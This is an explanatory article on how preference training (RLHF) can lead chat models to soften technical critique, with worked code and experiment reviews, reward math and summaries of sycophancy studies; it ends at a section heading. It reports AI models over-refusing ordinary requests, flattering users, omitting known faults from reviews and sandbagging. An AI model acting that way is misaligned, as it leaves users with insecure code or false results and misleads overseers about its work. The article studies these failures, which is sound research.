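# How training for helpfulness and harmlessness can suppress sharp technical critique

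## How preference training works and why critique can look harmful

Preference training is a stage in building chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people or other models rate higher. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to make a model helpful, so that it does what the user asked, and harmless, so that it refuses to help with a burglary or a bomb. People also use these models to review work, as when programmers ask them to find security holes or researchers ask what is wrong with an experiment.

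That work calls for adversarial critique, which means deliberately looking for how code, a design or an argument fails or could be attacked, and stating the findings plainly. This involves describing attacks, imagining failures and telling people they are wrong, and a rater might mark an answer down for any of these. Researchers disagree about how much preference training weakens critique in this way, how much of the weakness has other causes, and whether some of it is worth accepting.

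### A function, an experiment and four reviews

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, give a small programming task. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but allows no access to files outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's solution guarded the directory with startswith(), which checks whether one piece of text begins with another. A function of that kind might look like this:

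```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The check compares characters, not directories. The path /safedir_backup/keys.txt begins with the characters "/safedir", so the function opens the file, although it lies in a different directory. The critic model that OpenAI trained for the study caught this. A frank review along the same lines, a little fuller, would read:

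> This check does not confine access to /safedir. Anyone who controls the path can read /safedir_backup/keys.txt, because that path passes startswith(). A symbolic link inside /safedir that points to /etc/passwd also passes the check, since abspath() does not follow links. This code should not ship. It should resolve both paths with os.path.realpath() and compare them with os.path.commonpath(), and it needs a test with a similarly named directory.

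A softened review of the same code:

> Nice, readable function, and it's good that you check the path before opening the file. For extra robustness you might consider a stricter form of path validation, as string comparisons can behave unexpectedly in some edge cases. Overall, a solid starting point!

The other example is an invented experiment. A team trains a model on several thousand honest dialogues and claims that the method reduces deception. It puts 500 questions to the model before and after training, and the share of deceptive answers falls from 30% to 12%. The team has no control group, meaning no second copy of the model that got the same amount of training on neutral dialogues. The judge that labels answers as deceptive or honest is the trained model itself. A frank review:

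> The data do not support the claim. Without a control, the fall could come from any extra training, for instance because the answers got shorter and made fewer assertions. The trained model also grades its own answers, so it would score just as well if it had learned to mislead in ways it does not label as deception. The study needs a trained control copy, an independent judge that does not know which model wrote which answer, and human checks on a sample. Until it has them, the title should not say "reduces".

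And a softened one:

> This is a promising study of an important problem, and the drop from 30% to 12% is encouraging. Future work could strengthen the findings with additional baselines and complementary evaluation methods.

A softened critique is a review that omits, hedges or plays down faults the model could have reported. The softened reviews above contain little that is false, but they leave the programmer unaware of /safedir_backup and the research team still thinking it has a result. A review can be polite and still frank, for example by thanking the author warmly and explaining both holes in the function.

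Harshness is not a virtue in itself, either. A critic's recall is the share of the real faults that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. Suppose the two holes in the function are its only faults. The frank review and a review that names both holes along with six imaginary ones both have a recall of 100%, but the second has a precision of only 25%. McAleese and colleagues had raters judge separately whether a critique left out severe problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks. The raters then gave an overall mark for helpfulness.

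### From web text to a rated assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained version supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and bits of calendar trivia. Lambert argues that, with a light training recipe, the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. He expects this to be less true of the leading models as developers use more computation in the later stages.

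In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers usually count only its errors in predicting the answer, not the user's question. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used around 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and others published in 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written. SFT alone can shape critique, because a model trained on short, kind example reviews learns to write short, kind reviews before raters compare any answers.

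Then come the comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, usually an adapted copy of the SFT model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

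Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a reward model gives the softened review of the function 1.5 and the frank one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a rater would pick the softened review. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

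The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks the softened review and 1.31 when a rater picks the frank one, which pulls the two scores closer together. Each answer gets a single score, and a rater who values the finding but dislikes the manner can only give a net verdict. The reward model can learn whether the finding or the manner made the difference only from many other comparisons.

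In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what raters want, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. That is the model as it stands before preference training, seen as a probability for each possible answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training maximises as:

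average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ base policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the base policy. For each answer the trained model gives, we divide the answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base policy and take the natural logarithm, then average the results. If nothing has changed, the average is zero. An answer that has become ten times as likely counts as 2.3 in the average.

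The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β shrinks the penalty, so training pushes the model harder towards high-scoring answers. (In Lambert's textbook, β multiplies the penalty, so a large β means a weaker push.) In the ideal solution, the base policy still matters because training only changes the probabilities of answers that policy already gives.

### The helpful and harmless data of 2022

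The classic account of training for both goals at once is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers collected two separate sets of comparisons, about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one.

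It mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. When the researchers labelled a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The penalty that limited optimisation was also very weak. Its weight was 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000, and it typically lowered a score by less than 0.1.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on data for only one of these goals did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on harmlessness data usually scored the less helpful answer higher. Some early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

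Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. When a request is harmful, "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and hard to improve on. And because workers in the harmlessness task always picked the worse answer, the data showed little about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like. In *Constitutional AI*, a follow-up from the same company, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) said more bluntly that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

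This episode is limited evidence about technical critique for two reasons. First, the conflict eased as models grew. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%. Second, the comparisons contained hardly any code, since nobody had told the workers to test coding and most of them probably had little expertise in it. Any effect on code review would have had to carry over from conversations about other things. The training slightly improved the larger models at writing short Python functions, the one coding skill the team tested.

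Developers' methods have changed a good deal since then. By 2025 and 2026, they relied much more on automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass, and on AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic, for example, said in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses for use in training later versions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third kind of reward for open-ended tasks, a rubric of explicit criteria that a model scores one at a time.

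The newer rewards do not cover everything. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. An everyday request to review code or an experiment has no answer key, so the reward still has to rely on somebody's judgement of what makes a good review.

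### How a good critique can lose reward

One danger is that the content of a critique can look harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds of data may, in effect, first classify a request as ordinary or harmful and then score the answer by the standard for that class. Suppose a programmer asks how an attacker would get past the check in open_safe, and the reward model classifies the request as harmful. A refusal would then score well, and a review that gives the working path /safedir_backup/keys.txt would score badly, perhaps worse the more exact it is.

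The path is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. The programmer needs it to write a test, and an intruder could type it in. The frank review of the experiment has a milder version of the same problem, because it explains how a model could mislead people without its own judge noticing.

A model that learns this lesson too broadly will over-refuse, meaning it declines legitimate requests because they look harmful. Lambert gives a well-known example from the early chat models, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the model would not explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF itself for such replies. He thinks they reflected the balance developers chose when they selected the data, and the settings around the model, such as its standing instructions. A safety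 filter, which is a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes requests, can also produce a refusal without being part of the model's learned behaviour.

The other danger is that a critique may displease its readers. Authors dislike being told "Do not ship this", and a rater who cannot tell whether the fault is real may judge the answer by how it reads. The 2022 data offer some indirect support. Bai, Jones and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

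This evidence shows that raters can prefer a polished answer to a true one when nobody checks, but it doesn't show that they penalize criticism. Checking a technical review is slow. McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, needed about fifty minutes to write a critique of a single answer.

Without refusing anything, a model under this second kind of pressure can write the softened reviews quoted earlier or slide into sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The two overlap, but a model can soften a critique without being sycophantic. It is sycophantic if the programmer writes "I'm confident this check is airtight" and it agrees. If the programmer gives no opinion and the model still leaves out the hole it could have reported, it has softened the critique without agreeing with any stated belief.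 For this reason, the formal measure used by Shapira and colleagues counts only agreement with a false view that the user has stated or implied.

Developers know about these failures. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training, lists several to avoid, including judging a request harmful by its superficial features and helping with "a watered-down version of the task" without telling the user why. The list doesn't show how often Anthropic's models fail in these ways.

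### Cannot and does not

When a review doesn't mention the flaw in open_safe, the model may be unable to find it, or it may find the flaw and not report it, which is the only case that counts as suppression. The user sees the same review either way, so researchers have to vary the conditions to tell the two apart.

Suppose the base policy names a path like /safedir_backup in six reviews out of ten, and the model after preference training does so in one out of ten. The model could have lost the ability to find such paths, or it could still have the ability but not use it in an ordinary review. If researchers ask the trained model to list every input that defeats the check and the rate returns to six in ten, the model still had the ability, but the ordinary request did not bring it out. If the rate stays at one in ten however they ask, preference training may have damaged the ability, or the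 researchers may not yet have found the right way to ask. If the base policy never named the path either, the model probably had not learned enough before preference training began.

A fair test requires the model to find the fault itself and changes only the features of the request that might trigger caution or flattery, such as the word "attacker" or the author's evident pride in the code. Asking "does startswith() let /safedir_backup through?" reveals the fault, so a model that says yes has only recognised what someone else found.

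Askell and Carlsmith use the term "deceptive sandbagging" for intentionally giving a worse answer while implying that it is the model's best. Softened critique, as defined above, does not require intent. A model trained with higher scores for gentle reviews could leave out a flaw from habit, much as it might always open with a compliment.

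## The case that preference reward suppresses critique

Preference training could teach a model to leave flaws out of its reviews. If gentle reviews score even slightly higher than frank ones, training makes the gentle ones more likely, and more optimisation pressure strengthens the effect. Shapira and colleagues derive this effect mathematically for any behaviour that can be expressed as a number, then apply the result to sycophancy. They do not discuss code review or criticism of experiments, so extending the result to critique is an inference, though it requires no change to the mathematics.

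### The ideal trained model

For any given prompt, exactly one policy strikes the best balance between high reward and little drift from the base policy:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, such as a request to review open_safe, and y is a possible answer. The base policy gives that answer with probability π_base(y | x), and the ideal trained model gives it with probability π*(y | x). The answer's reward is r(x, y), β is the optimisation pressure, and e is the constant 2.718. Z(x) is the average of e^(β × r) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

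To see why no other policy does better, we can rearrange the quantity that training maximises into this form:

(1/β) × ln Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum occurs when the trained model equals π*.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns what this does to a behaviour. Let g be a number that describes the behaviour in an answer. For critique, g could be 1 if a review is frank and 0 if it isn't, so that the average of g is the share of frank reviews. Then:

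average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance under the base policy, which is the average of the product of g and e^(β × r) minus the product of their averages. Since Z(x) is always positive, the change has the same sign as the covariance. A behaviour therefore becomes rarer exactly when it is negatively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the answers the base policy already gives.

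That condition covers whatever tends to accompany the behaviour. Frank reviews may also be longer, more specific and more often right. If raters dislike bluntness but like specific findings, frankness could still correlate positively with reward overall, and training would then make frank reviews more common.

### How fast frank reviews disappear

Suppose 40% of the base policy's reviews of functions like open_safe are frank and 60% are mild, and every frank review earns a reward of 0 and every mild one a reward of 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of frank reviews by e^0 = 1 and that of mild reviews by e^1 ≈ 2.72. Z is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.72 ≈ 2.03, and the share of frank reviews falls to 0.4 / 2.03, or about 20%.

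Theorem 1 gives the same result. The average of g × e^(β × r) is 0.4, and the product of the averages is 0.4 × 2.03 = 0.81. The covariance is therefore −0.41, and dividing it by 2.03 gives a fall of 20 percentage points.

At β = 2 the share of frank reviews is 8%, and at β = 3 it is 3%. The base policy produces 1.5 mild reviews for each frank one, and each unit of β multiplies that ratio by 2.72, to about 4, then 11, then 30. The share of frank reviews never reaches zero, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number cannot make it zero.

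The effect depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. A difference of 0.1 at β = 10 has the same effect as a difference of 1 at β = 1, so a slight bias in the reward can change the outcome a lot if training optimises hard enough. With the weak penalty that Anthropic used in 2022, equivalent to a β of 1,000, a difference of 0.01 would in the ideal case multiply the odds by about 22,000. Real training runs may fall far short of that. Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimisation and a reward model with unlimited data, and they note that real systems have neither. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

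### When the shift is small, and when it reverses

The change is small when the base policy is already nearly certain. If a behaviour is either present or absent, the theorem becomes:

change in the frank share = p × (1 − p) × (m_frank − m_mild) / Z(x)

Here p is the share of frank reviews under the base policy, and m_frank and m_mild are the averages of e^(β × r) within each group. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.24 when p is 40%, but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. With the same rewards as before and β = 1, a base policy that is frank 99% of the time would still be frank about 97% of the time after training, because training shifts weight between answers and there are hardly any mild answers to shift weight towards.

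This suggests that training is fairly unlikely to suppress criticism of blatant faults. If nearly every review from the base policy says that the code crashes on an empty input, a modest preference for gentleness will change little. A strong preference can still reduce that share, which would fall from 99% to 83% at β = 3.

Rare findings are more easily suppressed. Suppose only 1% of the base policy's reviews mention a subtle flaw. At β = 1, that share falls to about 0.4%. The drop is less than one percentage point, but it removes nearly two thirds of the reviews that mention the flaw.

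The direction can also change as the pressure rises, because the average of e^(β × r) depends heavily on the few highest rewards, and more so as β grows. Suppose the starting shares are still 40% and 60%, but one frank review in twenty earns a reward of 3, perhaps because it includes a demonstration that proves the bug exists. The frank share still falls at β = 1, to 32%, but it rises to 66% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 3, where almost all the frank reviews are ones with the high reward. Shapira and colleagues use a similar counterexample to warn that comparing average rewards reliably predicts the direction only when the pressure is weak.

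### The harmlessness channel

The theorem leaves open why a frank review would earn less. One possible reason is that it looks harmful. Developers usually combine several scores, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with a weighted set of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and so on. A simple version with two signals is:

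reward = helpfulness − λ × apparent harm

The weight λ sets how much apparent harm counts against an answer. Suppose adding the dual-use path /safedir_backup/keys.txt to a mild review of open_safe raises its helpfulness score by 1.0 and its apparent harm score by 1.5. The reward then changes by 1.0 − 1.5λ, which is an increase of 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and a decrease of 0.5 at λ = 1. The addition lowers the reward whenever λ exceeds 2/3.

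In this example, the mild review, which leaves out the path, scores highest for any λ above 2/3. A refusal that scores 0 on both counts never beats it, and beats the frank review only when λ is above 2. So a penalty on harm can soften a critique without making the model refuse, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this.

The word "apparent" matters because a judge that recognises that a programmer is asking about their own code might score the path as harmless, and then no value of λ would penalise it. The numbers are invented, and Shapira and colleagues do not study harmlessness. Requests from network defenders are a natural place to look for this effect because they often use the same words as attackers' requests.

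### The approval channel

A frank review could also earn less because raters like it less. Shapira and colleagues trace how such a preference gets from raters into the reward. They look at prompts where the user holds a false belief, and sort the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, can't create a difference between the groups. Only mixed pairs can, so the paper defines the raters' bias on those pairs:

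B = average of ln[P(rater picks the agreeing answer) / P(rater picks the correcting answer)]

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters well and the reward model has enough data, agreeing answers receive an average reward that is higher than that of correcting answers by B. If the formula fits less well, agreeing answers still receive a higher average reward as long as B is positive and large compared with the error.

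By the same reasoning, if raters pick the mild review over the frank one 73% of the time, B is 1, the same difference as in the worked example. The table shows how weaker preferences would change a base policy that is frank 40% of the time.

| Raters pick the mild review | Difference in reward | Frank share at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 32% | 24% | 18% |
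| 73% | 1.00 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Raters can prefer mild reviews most of the time and still give frank ones a higher average reward, because B is an average of log-odds and a few lopsided results weigh heavily in it. Suppose nine in ten mild reviews each beat a frank one 60% of the time, but the tenth, which praises code that visibly crashes, wins only 2% of the time. Mild reviews then win 54% of all comparisons, yet B is slightly negative and frank reviews earn more on average. Raters could therefore keep training from suppressing frank reviews if they overwhelmingly reject the occasional mild review that hides an obvious fault.

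The paper offers two reasons why raters might favour agreement with the user. A rater may pick the answer that feels more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and pick the answer that seems true. If the second reason is common, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and do not test it.

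In code review, the most convenient rater is the programmer who wrote the code. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a review system for large codebases in which developers give a thumbs up or down to the machine's comments. A language model turns each rating into a one-sentence critique of the comment, and these critiques are used to train an AI judge. The model is also prompted to grade the quality of the developer's feedback, which may filter out some complaints that come only from hurt pride, but an annoyed developer's rating can still influence the judge's training.

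### What the experiments found

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests, mostly TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added a nudge from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or the follow-up "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

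The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" than for the tentative suggestions. On most prompts, the corrections had the higher average reward.

The researchers then split the prompts by which group had the higher reward, and applied increasing pressure with best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. (In the worked example, best-of-N would keep a frank review only if all N were frank, which happens 16% of the time for N = 2 and 3% of the time for N = 4.) As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of a Llama 3 model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic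 than the version trained only with SFT.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, since a measurement on one set of answers predicted the drift in answers from a different model. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is. The instructions that produced the agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging, and the paper acknowledges that style may explain some of the difference in reward. The reward models are also small compared with those that large developers use, and none of the questions were requests to review code or an experiment.

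### Earlier evidence on raters and flattery

The idea that raters reward agreement goes back at least to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one test, which resembles reviewing, the researchers asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and added a line such as "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants often gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written or liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

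To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors that a rater would prefer an answer. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

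Another experiment shows that it matters whether a correction explains the mistake. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had the reward model behind Claude 2 compare a persuasive answer that agreed with each one against an answer that corrected it. When the correction gave no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

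The researchers made the comparison deliberately hard by picking each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The result is fairly encouraging for critique, because the frank reviews of open_safe and the deception experiment explain each fault and so resemble the corrections that usually won. Human crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the agreeing answers. They did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, and a subtle flaw in an experiment is more like a hard misconception than an easy one.

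Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with the same reward model on an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy declined. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so it must have come partly from earlier training.

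In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. The company released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

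OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing before release. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

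This is the best real-world example of the approval channel, and it fits the conjecture about authors, since the people pressing thumbs-up were rating replies to their own messages. But it does not isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. If the main reward signal was restraining sycophancy, preference training can also discourage flattery, depending on what goes into the reward. OpenAI did not report whether the update made code reviews softer.

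### Do raters mark down sharp technical critique?

Applying this to critique assumes that raters score frank technical reviews lower than mild ones that are otherwise equally good. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues show this, and newer evidence suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. They applied it to three sets of human ratings: Anthropic's 2022 data, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

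In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52.5% in the third. These two rates are the upper two rows of the table above, so a modest preference could still add up under strong optimisation. The comparison is rough because validating answers also differ from challenging ones in other ways.

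Much of this preference is also deserved, since good code should get a good review. When users made valid claims about their own actions and work, raters preferred the more validating answer by 15.1 points in Anthropic's data, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were at most 2.3 points more likely to contain unwarranted agreement, and up to 4.1 points less likely to contain unwarranted pushback.

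Penalizing a code reviewer for unwarranted pushback, meaning reports of faults that aren't there, should improve its precision. But the reward model may learn too general a lesson. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contains many valid claims, responses that validate them may be rewarded for good reasons, and a model may still learn that agreeing with users earns reward.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases,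 compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a kind-sounding rubric can reward agreement, but not how often developers' rubrics do.

The closest evidence on technical critique comes from people who rated reviews of scientific papers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh et al., 2023) asked participants at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, to score reviews on a 7-point scale. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it. This comparison used 418 pairs of reviews, each pair scored by the same author for the same paper. The two reviews in each pair were similar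 in length and in the scores other people gave them. Authors also rated the negative reviews as less well supported by evidence.

Among people who had not written the paper (other reviewers, the senior reviewers who oversee them, and outside experts), Goldberg and colleagues found no strong link between how positive a review was and how highly it was rated. This supports the conjecture about authors and suggests that the approval channel depends largely on who is rating. A paid contractor judging a review of somebody else's code resembles the outside expert, while a ChatGPT user pressing thumbs-down resembles the author.

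The comparison is limited because a rejection can damage an author's career, which a list of bugs rarely does, and because a recommendation to reject is not the same as a blunt tone. The study also found that independent raters scored reviews about half a point higher when the researchers padded them with useless text. This bias could help frank reviews, because a full list of faults is longer than a vague compliment.

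In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), research software engineers named harsh comments and rude reviewers among their bad experiences. One added that dry comments can seem negative even when the reviewer doesn't intend it. But we can't infer from their dislike of rudeness how people would rate a machine's polite report of a serious bug.

Raters may sometimes not notice the difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices debugged two machine-learning models, each with four planted errors. Every participant used two chatbots, one that confirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the flattering chatbot, yet rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

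The corrections in that experiment were friendly and the group was small, but the result suggests that preference training can leave reviews too soft even when raters don't punish criticism. If raters like both kinds of answer equally, B is zero and their ratings neither suppress correction nor encourage it, so they wouldn't make a model that already wrote soft reviews more critical.

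## The case that earlier training matters more

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy usually starts before preference training. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning produce most of it, according to the paper, and preference training plays a smaller and less consistent part. If softened critique develops the same way, changing what raters reward would leave much of the softness in place.

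### Sycophancy at each stage

Tests of finished models can't show when a behaviour arose. Yang and colleagues therefore chose three small open models whose developers have released a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran three tests on every checkpoint.

The first test, SycEval, measures whether a model gives in when a user pushes back. The model answers a maths or medical question, and a user insists on a different answer. The user may simply disagree, claim to be an expert, offer an invented justification or cite an invented journal article. In half the trials the user makes the claim after the model answers, and in the other half the user makes it before the question in a new conversation. The score is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

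In the second test, users describe themselves, state a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and ask the model to take a side. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT, measures whether the model protects the user's self-image when asked for advice. Its prompts include posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model marks whether each answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

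The table gives the scores in per cent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
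| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine is about 0.3 points.

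On average, Tülu 3 became less sycophantic under pushback at both stages of training. The pre-trained model gave up 59% of its correct answers, and this fell to 51% after SFT and 45% after preference training. Both stages also lowered the rate on maths questions, but on medical questions SFT raised it from 61% to 80% before preference training cut it to 70%.

OLMo 3 moved in the opposite direction on opinions. SFT added 8 points and preference training added 2, but the largest increase, nearly 12 points, came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Someone who compared only the pre-trained and final models might have blamed raters for the whole 22-point increase.

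The 92% figure can understate the importance of preference training because it counts the whole score, including what the pre-trained model already had. The figure comes from the opinions row, where Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between pre-training and the end of preference training. Preference training supplied 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

The self-image score, an average of four of ELEPHANT's seven measures, also leaves out the one closest to softened critique. That measure is how often the model avoids direct guidance when the Reddit community judged the user to be in the wrong. SFT raised this rate from 8% to 66% in OLMo 3 and from 7% to 67% in Tülu 3. Preference training then raised it to 84% and 83%, but lowered it slightly in SmolLM3, from 73% to 69%. Human replies avoided direct guidance only 4% of the time.

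SFT still causes most of that evasiveness, as Yang and colleagues argue, but preference training added 16 to 18 points in two of the three models. OLMo 3 did become less deferential in one respect, accepting these users' framing in 71% of cases after preference training, down from 88%.

The pre-trained models' scores are the least reliable because these models often produce malformed text. On the self-image test, the researchers kept only 15–48% of their answers after removing incoherent or irrelevant ones.

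### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

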